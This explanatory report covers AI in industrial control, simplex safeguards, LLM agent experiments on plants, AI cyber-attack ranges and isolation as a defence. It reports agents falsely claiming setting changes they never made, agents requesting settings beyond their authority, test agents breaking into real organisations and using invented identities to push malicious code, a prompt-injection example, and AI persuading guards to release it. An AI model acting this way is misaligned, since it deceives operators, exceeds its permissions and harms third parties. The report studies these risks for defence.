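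| 4–5 | Business networks | Language models and AI agents improve business processes; other AI analyses plant data and looks for intruders |

Level 1 is the only level where the examples include AI that may act on the equipment without a person in between. The list mixes established uses with potential ones, so it does not show how common any of them is.

An AI system that only gives advice can still be expensive when it is wrong. CISA gives the example of an invented company that wants 30 days' warning of generator failures and hopes to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. False warnings could lead the company to replace good equipment too early, and this risk grows when failures are rare. Suppose the company has 200 generators, two of which will fail in the coming month. A model that seems accurate, catching 90% of failing generators and wrongly flagging 5% of healthy ones,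 will flag 1.8 failing and 9.9 healthy generators on average, so only about 15% of its warnings will be real. For this reason, CISA tells owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. It also warns that false alarms distract operators and lead to further mistakes.

Researchers have also given AI more direct control. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4, a large language model (LLM) of the kind that powers chatbots, controlled a building's temperature. After seeing a few examples, it did about as well as controllers that had learned by trial and error.

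An LLM can also write the program for a PLC. The LLM then sends no commands itself, but its mistakes may stay in the controller for years. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that tests such programs on 100 tasks in moving and handling materials. Ordinary checks look at the form of a program and its connections to sensors and motors. The simulator runs the program against a machine that responds, so it can reveal that a conveyor starts before the previous item has cleared it. Some programs passed the ordinary checks but failed the task or broke a safety condition. A town whose contractor writes pump programs with an LLM should test them on a spare controller with simulated level readings before loading them at the station.

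### What the December 2025 guidance warns against and permits

The guidance, published on 3 December 2025, has four principles. Owners should understand AI, including how its makers developed it and how it can fail, and train their staff to understand it too. They should ask whether the plant needs AI. They should decide who is responsible for it and test it outside the working plant first. They should keep people in charge and have a way to keep operating without it.

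The second principle resembles Danzig's rule about the core mission. CISA wants owners to consider whether what they already have would do the job before they buy something more complicated. It also asks whether they have the staff and security to look after an AI system. A town with two public works employees may have to rule one out for that reason alone.

Several of the risks CISA lists apply to the AI that sets the speed of sewage pumps. A model drifts when conditions move away from its training data. If a developer paves over a field, rain reaches the wells sooner, and a model trained on ten years of earlier rainfall will start the pumps too late. An attacker can also poison the training data, altering records so that the model later makes harmful choices. Changing the locks and passwords afterwards does not undo this, because the model has already been trained on the altered records.

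If a model runs a pump dry and the pump burns out, an engineer may not be able to find out why the model did it. This slows the repair and makes an audit harder. CISA mentions tools meant to explain a model's decisions but considers it an open question whether they are good enough for industrial plants. Geer's demand for a useful explanation of every decision would therefore rule out many current models.

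Staff also lose the skill to run the plant by hand, much as Bainbridge predicted for earlier automation. CISA recommends teaching them to check the AI's output against other sources, including vibration sensors and their own senses.

LLMs add a risk called prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. For example, a contractor's maintenance report might contain a hidden instruction to ignore high-level alarms. A conventional pump controller isn't vulnerable to this attack because it doesn't take reports as input.

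LLMs also hallucinate, or make up plausible but false information. CISA concludes that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". It uses "safety" only for physical safety, so the warning clearly covers an LLM that decides whether to shut down an overheating reactor, but not one that drafts a maintenance budget. It is less clear whether the warning covers an LLM that chooses everyday targets, such as the water level in a tank. This is not ordinarily considered a safety decision, but a bad target can bring the tank close to overflowing.

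The guidance is voluntary. It accepts machine learning in the layers that run the plant, and LLMs in the business layers, where they can work on data exported from the plant. Owners should "limit" control by AI without a person in the loop, but the guidance doesn't forbid it. Where AI changes the control logic, owners should add limits, independent sensors or points where a person has to step in. They should also be able to fall back on ordinary automation or manual control, and their contracts should let them turn AI features off.

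CISA also prefers arrangements in which the plant pushes its data out and the AI has no permanent access to the plant. A data diode would enforce this, but it would also block the AI's commands. A person would then have to enter the AI's recommendations by hand, or the owner would have to open another path into the plant. Running the AI on a computer at the plant avoids the outside link, and CISA tells owners to ask suppliers whether they offer this.

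Having a person approve each command works when there is time. An operator can review a pumping schedule in the evening, but she can't approve a speed change every ten seconds, and if the first two hundred were fine, she will probably stop reading the rest. CISA cautions that problems can escalate before operators notice them.

### A simple controller that takes over

An owner who wants AI to act faster than people can check needs another way to stop it. The usual design is the simplex architecture. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI in engineering and operations, traces it to work by the computer scientist Lui Sha in 2001. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller runs the plant, although nobody has proved it safe. A simple controller can bring the plant to safety. A monitor hands control to the simple controller when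 the plant gets too close to a limit. Engineers first used the design to test new controllers on dangerous equipment and to update software while the equipment was running.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises that the simple controller does not have to do the same job as the complicated one. For example, an AI might run a whole waterworks to save electricity, with a backup that can only close one valve. Engineers then have to verify the backup and the monitor, which are small, and can leave the AI unverified. Saltzer and Schroeder applied the same principle to shared computers, where they wanted the protection mechanism to be small enough to inspect closely.

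A second copy of the AI would make a poor backup because, like any identical spare, it would have the same design faults as the original. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that such faults are common in learned components.

The monitor has to act while the backup still has time to work. If the plant can approach the limit at no more than *v* metres per second, the backup needs *T* seconds, and the sensor may be wrong by *e* metres, the handover has to take place at a distance of at least

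*d* = *v* × *T* + *e*

from the limit. The same reasoning gives a train's stopping distance, although a train slows down as it brakes.

### A tank that an AI cannot overfill

Take a tank with a surface area of 100 square metres, which an AI controller fills and empties. Water flows in at most 0.2 cubic metres a second faster than it flows out, so the level rises by at most

0.2 ÷ 100 = 0.002 metres a second.

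The inlet valve closes within 60 seconds. During that time the level can rise by no more than

0.002 × 60 = 0.12 metres.

The owner therefore installs a separate level switch 12 centimetres below the rim, plus an allowance for the switch's error. If the water can rise 3 centimetres above the switch's setting before the switch responds, it goes 15 centimetres below the rim. When the switch trips, it cuts the power that holds the valve open, and a spring closes the valve even if the AI is still signalling it to open.

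The calculation doesn't depend on how the AI works. The owner can retrain it, replace it with another company's model or lose control of it to an intruder, and the tank still won't overflow. This protection reduces usable storage by 15 cubic metres, less than 4% of the capacity if the tank is four metres deep. The switch can be a float with a pair of contacts, a non-programmable safeguard like the hard-wired trips in older chemical and nuclear plants.

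The calculation depends on the tank and its pipes. If the AI also controls the outlet, the figure of 0.2 has to hold with the outlet shut, since the AI may shut it. If the town installs a bigger inlet pump and the net flow doubles, the level can rise 24 centimetres and the switch is too high. A valve that has stiffened with age and takes 90 seconds to close allows a rise of 18 centimetres, which is also too much. Somebody has to time the valve every so often and repeat the calculation whenever the plant changes, which is easy to forget because the tank works normally in the meantime.

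### What the switch leaves open

The switch stops the tank from overflowing, but the AI can still empty it and leave the fire brigade without water. A second switch near the bottom could close the outlet to keep a reserve, but this would cut off the town's supply, even if a hospital needed the water more than the fire brigade did. The AI can also do damage while keeping the water between the two switches, for example by opening and closing the inlet every few minutes until the valve wears out, or by leaving the tank almost full for weeks so that the water goes stale. The owner can add a device for each harm that somebody thinks of, but each device needs maintenance and can stop the plant by mistake.

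Shared parts are another weakness, so the switch needs its own sensor, like any other shutdown system. In *Grounds for Suspicion*, Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues (2021) simulated an attacker who falsified a reactor's level readings so gradually that the reactor overflowed before the system for detecting false readings raised an alarm. False data on the network does not affect a float that touches the water.

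The inlet valve is harder to separate, because the AI and the switch both use it. If the valve fails to close one time in a hundred and the water reaches the switch once a year, the tank overflows about once a century, which may be acceptable. If a badly trained AI fills the tank to the switch once a week, the tank overflows about every two years. The guard is as reliable as before, but it has to act far more often. The owner can install a second valve for the switch alone, or make each trip last until a person resets it, so that somebody notices the first trip and looks into the cause.

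A guard also trips when it doesn't need to. The switch is set for the fastest possible inflow, but on most days the net flow may be only 0.05 cubic metres a second. The level would then rise 3 centimetres while the valve closed, and with the 3-centimetre allowance the switch could safely be 6 centimetres below the rim. The other 9 centimetres, or 9 cubic metres of storage, go unused. A computer that measured the flow could raise and lower the limit, as positive train control calculates a different stopping distance for each train. It would need a flow meter, a program and somebody to verify both, so the guard would be less simple.

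The same problem affects more complicated machines. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that a simplex system can give the complicated controller only as much freedom as engineers have proved the backup can handle. If the proof covers less than the backup can handle, the backup takes over too early. The other common method, a filter that continually corrects the commands, can make the equipment switch rapidly back and forth. Jäger and colleagues instead prepare several simple controllers and let the system select among them according to the situation, which gives the complicated controller more freedom. In their tests on mobile robots, the system stayed safe when they introduced faults and when the complicated controller had learned by imitating another.

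*Synergistic Simplex* describes an earlier design in which the backup can instead pass some information to the complicated controller to reduce handovers. This probably helps production, but it also links two parts that the owner would rather keep separate.

### A language model on a real air-handling plant

*Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) tested LLM agents on a working plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. These agents are programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions. The plant dries and cools the air for a test chamber, and several research groups use it every day. An agent had to make the air slightly more humid or the chamber slightly warmer by changing one setting of the plant's programmable logic controller (PLC).

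Every command went through a fixed layer of software outside the agent. The layer checked whether the agent was allowed to change that setting, whether the new value was within range and whether a person had recently changed anything. It also limited the size of each change, the total change and how often changes could be made. If a command passed, the layer wrote the value to the PLC, read it back and recorded it. The layer could only reject commands, unlike a simplex backup, which can take over the plant.

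The agents reached the target in 12 of 14 runs. All eight humidity runs succeeded within 21 minutes of the first accepted command, and four of the six temperature runs succeeded within 65 minutes. The other two temperature runs began with an unusually warm chamber, so they do not show whether the agents could have succeeded. The layer refused 25 of the agents' 61 commands. Of those 25, 15 were for settings the agents were not allowed to change, nine would have exceeded the limit on total change, and one was too large a step.

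Joo and Kim deliberately did not tell the agents which setting they were allowed to change, so the agents had to find out by trying, which helps explain the 41% refusal rate. Eleven of the refused commands were for the temperature of the chilled water, which the plant's own notes recommend adjusting together with the supply air. The agents were therefore making a sensible engineering choice outside their authority. Better knowledge of the plant would not have stopped them, and only the layer did.

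The layer could not prevent false reports. In at least four of the 14 runs, the agent reported settings changes that it had not made. One agent issued no command for three hours and ten minutes while reporting five changes, four of them with values it claimed to have read back. It twice saw that the setting had not moved and blamed the plant. An operator relying on this agent's messages would have looked for a broken valve. CISA's person in the loop therefore needs a record of commands from the guard or the PLC rather than from the AI.

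Joo and Kim also ran a larger test that asked models of different sizes to interpret readings and diagnose faults from the plant's past records. Some models received a written description of the plant, about 45,000 characters long. With the description, a model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 0.737, where 1 is roughly full marks, while a model with about 750 billion parameters scored 0.672 without it. The smaller model needs much less computing power, so an owner could run it on site without an internet connection. Writing a good description may therefore be more useful to a plant that wants to stay isolated than renting the most powerful model.

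### Keeping a simulated chemical plant running

In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) give agents the harder job of keeping a chemical plant running after something breaks. The simulated plant makes acetone and has eleven independent interlocks. Each one overrides the controls when a pressure, temperature or level passes a limit, and six of them also stop the plant. An agent can change production targets and start standby pumps but can't bypass an interlock. The experiment is mostly about needless stops, since the interlocks are there to prevent anything worse.

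Vyas and Mercangöz prepared 20 scenarios with one to three faults each. With no agent, the plant stopped in 18 of them. They then tried four language models with five ways of checking the agent's proposals. The first used another call to the same model to review the plan. The second ran the plan 30 minutes ahead in a copy of the simulator. The third applied fixed rules about the agent's authority, its evidence and the required procedure, and the fourth combined these rules with the simulation. The fifth checked only that the plant could carry out the command. The table shows how many of the 20 scenarios ended in a stop.

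| Model | No check | Second LLM call | Simulation | Rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, deciding repeatedly | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, deciding on new alarms | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B, deciding on new alarms | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B, deciding on new alarms | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, deciding on new alarms | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

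Every arrangement did better than leaving the plant alone. The checks mattered most for the smallest model and for the agent that could intervene every five minutes throughout a fault. They made little difference for the other three models, which acted only when something new happened. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once per scenario, so a gap of one or two stops may be chance. But the results give little support for having a second LLM supervise the first, since adding one made things worse in two of the five rows.

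One failure shows why an agent's commands need to be checked. A drum that holds liquid for the distillation column was leaking. The unchecked agent lowered the drum's target level, which made the controls draw off even more liquid. The plant stopped after about 23 minutes, compared with 46 when nobody intervened. The command was within the permitted range, so a limit on the setting would not have blocked it. The simulation led to a better choice, which was to reduce production and the demand for liquid from the drum until the leak ended.

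Vyas and Mercangöz compare the agents with no response at all, so their results don't show how much the language model adds to a simple relay that starts a standby pump when the first one stops. Almost every arrangement failed in seven scenarios, which leaves eleven that the agents could rescue. In eight of those eleven, at least one pump had failed and a standby pump was available. The relay would have dealt with the four in which nothing else was wrong, and perhaps with some of the others. The three slow faults in the reactor, such as a vent that gradually loses capacity, are better evidence for the agents because they call for judgement about the whole plant.

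The simulation also paused while the agents computed their decisions. In one scenario, the plant stops 6.9 minutes (414 seconds) after a pump fails. Mistral 7B with the simulation check averaged 405 seconds per decision, and in a separate test the monitoring system needed about two minutes to confirm this kind of fault. On a real plant, Mistral's decision would probably have come too late. GPT-5 nano without a check took 8 seconds, and a relay responds in a fraction of a second. Adding a slow check to a fast agent may remove the speed that made the agent useful.

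Vyas and Mercangöz estimate that checked agents save $209,000 to $265,000 with the three better models, out of a loss of about $399,000 across the 20 scenarios. Roughly 90% of that loss comes from their assumption that each stop costs $20,000, so the number of stops is more informative than the dollar figures.

### When the ordinary controller is better

*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) compared an LLM with model predictive control, a conventional method in chemical plants, on a simulated distillation column that separates two liquids. Model predictive control uses equations for the column to calculate the best next move. The LLM set new purity targets every five minutes and left the conventional controller to reach them.

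The LLM helped when the column had to move to a new target under conditions that the equations fit poorly. In the favourable cases, its accumulated error was at most about 36% of the conventional controller's. When the column only had to hold steady against a disturbance, such as a sudden increase in the feed, adding the LLM made the error about ten times larger.

Rosenthal then added a gate that copied the state of the column, simulated each proposal for 30 minutes and tested the result against nine limits. If the proposal broke one, the gate kept the last accepted target. In one set of tests with a disturbance, the gate cut the worst accumulated error from 11.46 to 0.774, but this was still worse than the conventional controller alone, at about 0.38. In some failures, the LLM had abandoned the purity target. Adding one line to its instructions reduced this from six runs in ten to none,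 which fixed that problem better than the gate did.

The gate also interfered more than Rosenthal wanted. Of its 590 interventions in a larger test, 534 happened when the required purity was exactly at a safety limit. The tank would have the same problem if its owner told the AI to hold the water exactly at the switch's level. Rosenthal also counts 318 actively harmful proposals that the gate corrected, so removing it would be a mistake. The owner has to set the targets and limits together, with some distance between them.

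Rosenthal's single-author study is unreviewed and used only one simulated column, and the size of the effects varied with the language model. Rosenthal recommends leaving routine control to the conventional controller and using an LLM, behind a gate, only when the plant has to be re-planned.

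## Isolation as a defence against capable AI attackers

Isolation protects a plant from an outside AI whatever the AI is trying to do, because commands sent over outside networks can't reach the equipment. A level switch that stops a tank from overflowing gives similar protection against an AI that runs the tank. The owner doesn't need to know whether a criminal or a foreign army is using the AI, or whether it has goals its developers never intended. Isolation matters more now that AI models can break into a well-protected simulated office network for a few hundred dollars. But it doesn't stop people from carrying infected files into a plant, and some essential services can't work without outside connections.

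### What AI attackers can do

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system and takes seven steps to complete. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that by February 2026 the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps and never completed more than three. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview also failed to complete the range. However, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* notes that the model got stuck on the range's ordinary computers, so the failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten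 attempts.

Ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate well. It could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. If it is 30%, an attacker who can try five times has a

1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%

chance of succeeding at least once. The range makes this easier than it would be at a real plant, since nobody defends it and the model starts with access to the network. At a plant with someone on watch, the first failed attempt might be the last.

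AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. It simulates the office and research network of a well-secured company, and has no industrial equipment. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports the results, which AISI published on 1 December. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

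Real networks would probably be harder to break into. Zero Energy had automatic protection software but no staff looking for intruders. AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards and one of Windows' defences, and a mistake in the range's network settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but warned that it does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

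The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton tested AI models on real industrial equipment in an isolated laboratory in Virginia, which imitates a factory with PLCs, a SCADA system, a motor and a robotic arm. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the models met all eight of the company's objectives, and that one run took just over 16 minutes to get from the outer defences to the control zone. The models had to wait for a person's approval before anything physical happened and, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), before exploiting a weakness. The test therefore doesn't show that they could have done all this unsupervised.

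Firewalls and divided networks slowed the models, but they often found a way around them. In one run, a local-control setting blocked a remote command to start a motor. Elsewhere, a single SCADA gateway already had working connections to 14 devices, including every PLC the models had identified, so whoever controlled the gateway could reach them all. The models mostly used default passwords and the equipment's ordinary commands, as a skilled engineer could have done. Their advantage was speed, since one run combined work that used to take several specialists days.

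Planning an attack is easier than carrying one out. The security company Frenos found that three leading commercial models produced workable plans for attacking water and power systems in about nine attempts out of ten, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. But the models sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access they didn't have. Real attacks have so far followed this pattern. Dragos reported in May that somebody using mostly Anthropic's Claude had broken into Mexican government networks and picked out a water-sector system as a way into the control equipment, but there was no evidence that the attacker reached it. Nobody has publicly attributed to AI either this summer's attacks on American waterworks or an attack that stopped a British gas-turbine plant for four days.

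### Tests that reached real organisations

In the summer of 2026, isolation that depended on configuration failed in some tests of AI agents, and the agents attacked organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. OpenAI acknowledged in July that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had broken into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models (InfoCom, *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές*, 2026). Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its test runs and found three in which Claude models had broken into real companies. Two of those companies learned of it from Anthropic. In August, Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark model had broken into another company during testing.

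Three break-ins in 141,000 runs is one in 47,000, so a developer that carries out 47,000 runs can expect about one break-in at that rate. It is also hard to predict from a test's goal who might be harmed. An agent with no aim of harming a water utility may still attack one if the utility's computers seem useful for solving an exercise.

AISI had an incident of its own, although no agent escaped from confinement. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, as was standard in its cyber tests. CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* reports that AISI examined 122 runs and found 19 unapproved actions involving real people or organisations, in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented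 identities to persuade its maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. OpenAI notes that the instructions specified which networks the agents could attack, but didn't explicitly cover how they could use the internet.

An open letter with 499 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asks developers to disconnect models capable of cyberattacks from the internet by default. This would protect everybody, including utilities that can't afford to protect themselves. But it depends on every developer complying, and developers can't disconnect open-weight models, which anybody can download and run. AISI found that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by four to seven months in cyber skills. If that gap holds, an open-weight model could match the one that completed Cooling Tower by about the end of 2026. Frenos found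 a wider gap in attack planning, where the best open-weight model succeeded in 36% of attempts. In either case, a plant needs protection that doesn't depend on who is running the AI.

### Limits that more intelligence can't remove

The hardest case for isolation is a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* (2025), Vermeer and Heitzenrater of the think tank RAND hypothesise that reliable safeguards are feasible, because even a superintelligence would have to obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics. They want defences that make an attack take more time, computing power or energy and make it more likely that somebody notices, though they do not claim that any defence would be perfect.

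Secret keys show the limit on computation most clearly. A modern key may be 256 bits long, which allows 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, or about 10⁷⁷. A machine trying a billion billion keys a second would take about 2 × 10⁵¹ years, on average, to find the right one. A cleverer attacker might find a flaw in the encryption method that makes guessing unnecessary, and nobody has proved that the common methods have no such flaw.

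Information theory gives a stronger guarantee. Suppose a dispatcher sends a breaker a single digit, 1 for open or 0 for close. She and the receiver share a secret digit chosen by a coin toss. She flips the command before sending it if the secret digit is 1 and sends it unchanged if it is 0. Somebody who intercepts a 1 knows that the command was either "open" with a secret 0 or "close" with a secret 1, and the two are equally likely. No computer can do better than guess, however intelligent its software, because the intercepted digit contains no information about the command. This method, called a one-time pad, works for messages of any length if the secret is random, as long as the message, and never reused.

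Vermeer and Heitzenrater use a similar example, in which two people, Alice and Bob, try to keep a message secret from an AI called AIvan. As AIvan becomes more capable, they move their keys offline, shield their equipment against radio signals, adopt encryption meant to resist quantum computers and finally use a one-time pad.

Secrecy is rarely a power company's main concern, though. An attacker who can alter the dispatcher's message can flip the bit without knowing its value, and the breaker will do the opposite of what she ordered. The receiver therefore needs authentication too, as the railways' radio links do. Some authentication methods have guarantees as strong as the one-time pad's, but they also require the company to deliver fresh random keys to each substation and keep them secret.

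Physical limits help most with isolation. An AI can't send a command over a cable that doesn't exist, and it can't send a signal backwards through a data diode that has a light source at one end and only a light sensor at the other. But this guarantee covers only one path, and a plant may have others that its owner has forgotten.

### Files, people and time

Sceptics can point out that people have already defeated many of these safeguards. Stuxnet reached isolated equipment, and thieves regularly get round good encryption by stealing a password. If ordinary hackers can do this, a superintelligence presumably can too.

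Stuxnet is a good argument against relying on isolation as most plants practise it, but a weaker one against isolation in general, because it didn't break a physical limit. The engineers at Natanz let it in by carrying files into the plant, and a plant that accepted fewer files and inspected them on a separate machine would have been harder to infect. Vermeer and Heitzenrater have good reason to say that intelligence doesn't make an attacker all-powerful. But a list of things an attacker can't do doesn't show that a particular waterworks is secure, and they present their conclusion as a hypothesis to test.

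The people who work at an isolated plant may be its weakest point, since an AI could try to persuade one of them to connect a cable. In the early 2000s the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI in a few text conversations, and some of the volunteers guarding him agreed to let him out. This is thin evidence, because others refused and the conversations remain private. The refusal in AISI's incident is only a single case, though a real one.

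Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that persuasion is uncertain and risks detection, and that owners can make it harder by requiring several people to approve an action. Suppose an AI can persuade any one employee 30% of the time. If three employees each have to agree, and decide independently, the chance of persuading all three is

0.3³ = 0.027,

or about 3%. An AI that tried this at 100 plants would still have a 94% chance of succeeding at one or more of them. On the other hand, it would fail at about 97 plants, and one employee who reported the attempt could put all the rest on guard.

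The calculation also assumes that the three employees decide independently, and they may not. A forged emergency order from the head office might convince all of them. If the AI could produce an order that convincing one time in twenty, adding more employees would never bring its chance of success below 5%. Phoning the head office on a known number to check the order would help more than requiring a fourth signature.

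Another objection, that hardening takes years while AI improves in months, is true of some jobs but not others. American railways have known about the weakness in their end-of-train radios for some 20 years and are still replacing them, but Plymouth cut off its water towers and lift stations within a day or so. Utilities can therefore do the simplest part, disconnecting equipment that doesn't need a connection, before AI improves much further.

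The range of possible attacks is a harder objection to answer. A superintelligence trying to kill people could attack food, cars, laboratories and weapons as well as power stations, or use science nobody has thought of yet. Isolating waterworks would not stop a new disease. Vermeer and Heitzenrater's approach is therefore at best a partial defence against superintelligence, although it also protects against the criminals and governments that attack infrastructure today.

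### A weapon that copies itself

Dubber and Lazar (2025), two researchers at the Australian National University, worry about a less capable attacker that may arrive sooner. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* describes military software that plans and carries out cyberattacks without human direction. Dubber and Lazar expect governments to aim it at electricity, fuel and water supplies, because threatening to cut these off gives them power over an enemy. A small country might also want a system that retaliates automatically after its leaders have died or lost contact. Competition would push governments to deploy such weapons before they had finished testing them.

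Software that escapes human control can copy itself to other computers, and it needs no fuel, unlike a robot tank, which would soon run out. Suppose it has spread to 10,000 machines and defenders clean 99.9% of them. Ten copies remain, and if their number doubles every week unnoticed, there are more than 10,000 again after ten weeks.

Dubber and Lazar knew of no public evidence that anybody had deployed such a weapon. They thought AI tools could already perform every stage of an attack almost independently, except choosing and carrying out the damage at the end, and that the main remaining difficulty was combining the tools. The range results of 2026 support them on this point, since single models now complete whole attacks. The copying is more speculative, because large models need powerful hardware and a model split among computers around the world would run slowly. Dubber and Lazar reply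 that companies have failed to notice thefts of hundreds of gigabytes, and that the simple worms WannaCry and NotPetya did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017. Those worms show that software can spread widely without being sophisticated, but they were a few hundred kilobytes long and didn't have to carry a model.

CISA's CI Fortify programme asks utilities to prepare for weeks or months of isolation before reconnecting. But an attacker that nobody can fully remove could still be on the internet by then, and the utilities would face the same danger again. Dubber and Lazar therefore want critical networks divided into separate segments, with analogue fail-safes and a way for local staff to take control when they no longer trust the computers. They also ask for manual signalling, recovery plans that don't need a network, and paper or other non-digital copies of critical records.

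They stress that their advice is "not a call for a wholesale return to manual operation". Most of it is old advice that owners have neglected because of cost or confidence in their outer defences. The advice includes no estimate of that cost. The manual override also has to bypass the computers. A switch wired to the motor does this, but a button marked "manual" on a SCADA screen still depends on them.

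### A short list of systems to disconnect

Erik Vaughan, a cybersecurity entrepreneur, made a more specific proposal in October 2026. He argued for limiting what AI can reach, which is an engineering problem that people already know how to solve, whereas making AI trustworthy is a research problem with no deadline. Computertrends' *Firma řízená agenty* reports that he fears what AI can reach rather than AI itself. He does not oppose the technology, and AI agents do much of the work at his own company.

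Vaughan thinks firewalls and similar defences used to work partly because an expert needed weeks to find one badly configured machine, and that AI has removed that delay. He cites an attack in Taiwan in July in which up to eight AI agents, working almost without human help, hit the government's email system, its nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. He also mentions an attack on Minnesota's waterworks, where the attackers didn't need AI.

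Vaughan would take systems off public networks only if their capture could endanger many lives. His list covers control of the electricity grid, water and sewage, settlement of payments between banks, air traffic control, emergency dispatch centres, and the command of weapons. These systems would communicate over private lines, and any data leaving them would pass through a data diode. He answers the objection about cost by noting that power companies own so much spare optical fibre along their routes that they rent it out. This is a reasonable answer for large substations, but it is much less convincing for a sewage pump at the edge of a small town.

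Some of the systems on the list can't be closed completely. An emergency dispatch centre has to take calls from the public, and many of those calls now travel over the same kind of network as internet traffic. The centre could keep the computers that send out ambulances on a private network and have a person type in each address, but this would slow down every call. Even if a power company isolated its control room perfectly, the electricity grid would still be exposed, because an intruder at an inverter manufacturer could switch off rooftop solar inverters.

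Vaughan's second rule is to keep AI out of the isolated network. Private lines don't protect a plant from a system its owner has installed, and companies already sell AI agents for plants with no outside connection. He would let a model outside the plant read data that came through a diode, but no AI could act as a controller or operator, or have access to the valves. This rule is stricter than the advice CISA and its partners gave in December 2025, which allows AI to control equipment within limits. The rule would forbid an AI from running a tank even with an independent level switch, so the owner would lose whatever electricity the AI would have saved. But an inspector can check a ban much more easily than a set of limits.

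Vaughan accepts that an air gap would not stop an intelligence service with someone working for it inside the plant. He says that with isolation, an attack that a machine might otherwise stumble into again requires a person, a plan and physical presence. But that person may not know he is helping. A technician may bring in a software update that includes code from a public project like the one AISI's agent tried to corrupt. Malware that gets in this way still has to work without further instructions, because the plant is isolated.

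Vaughan answers the objection that critical systems are already isolated by saying that many only appear to be. He cites a CISA report on election systems, which found that the air gap was often only assumed and that testers took complete control of the network within hours or days. He also mentions that the power grid has mandatory security standards, but Minnesota's waterworks were reachable through mobile modems. The grid's standards don't apply to waterworks, so this is better evidence that waterworks need their own rules.

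Vaughan's answer to the inconvenience of isolation is also incomplete. In 2021 an attack on Colonial Pipeline's billing system stopped fuel deliveries in the eastern United States, even though the attackers hadn't touched the pipeline's controls. Vaughan concludes that owners should isolate whatever can cause physical harm and leave billing connected. But isolating the pumps would not have kept the fuel flowing if the company was unwilling to run them without its billing system. Owners also need to be able to operate for a while without their connected systems.

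### Using AI to defend a plant

The argument for more automation in defence is speed. If a plant installs software updates only at its yearly shutdown, a flaw discovered at a random time stays unpatched for six months on average. Attackers with AI may need only hours to find and use it. Steffenson writes that people put off dealing with the security risks of connecting critical systems, and that the delay felt manageable for decades.

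The plant's owner can also use AI to find flaws. In the summer of 2025, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, had Claude imitate attacks on a realistic model of a water treatment plant. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* gives the laboratory's estimate that reconstructing an attack took three hours instead of several weeks. At that speed, engineers could change a defence and repeat the attack the same day to see whether the change had worked. Anthropic supplied the AI model and has an interest in the result, but several newer models have since overtaken the one used, Claude Sonnet 4.

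None of this gave Claude any authority over a working plant. AISI took the same precaution when it used AI to look for configuration mistakes in its own research platform. It ran the models on a staging version, a separate copy for testing. Over two weeks, its staff found and fixed several real problems.

A waterworks could similarly copy its PLC programs and network settings onto spare equipment with no link to the plant, and let an AI attack the copy. An engineer would check each flaw the AI reported, test the repair on the spare equipment and then carry it into the plant. Even if the AI were wrong or hostile, it could not move a valve directly. It could still propose a repair that contained a new flaw, so someone who understands the program has to read the repair before loading it.

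The copy also needs protection, because anyone who had both it and the AI's findings would know how to attack the plant. An agent attacking the copy may also look for a way out of it, as the incidents in the summer showed. The spare equipment should therefore have no cable to the plant or the internet, so the AI has to run on a computer on site.

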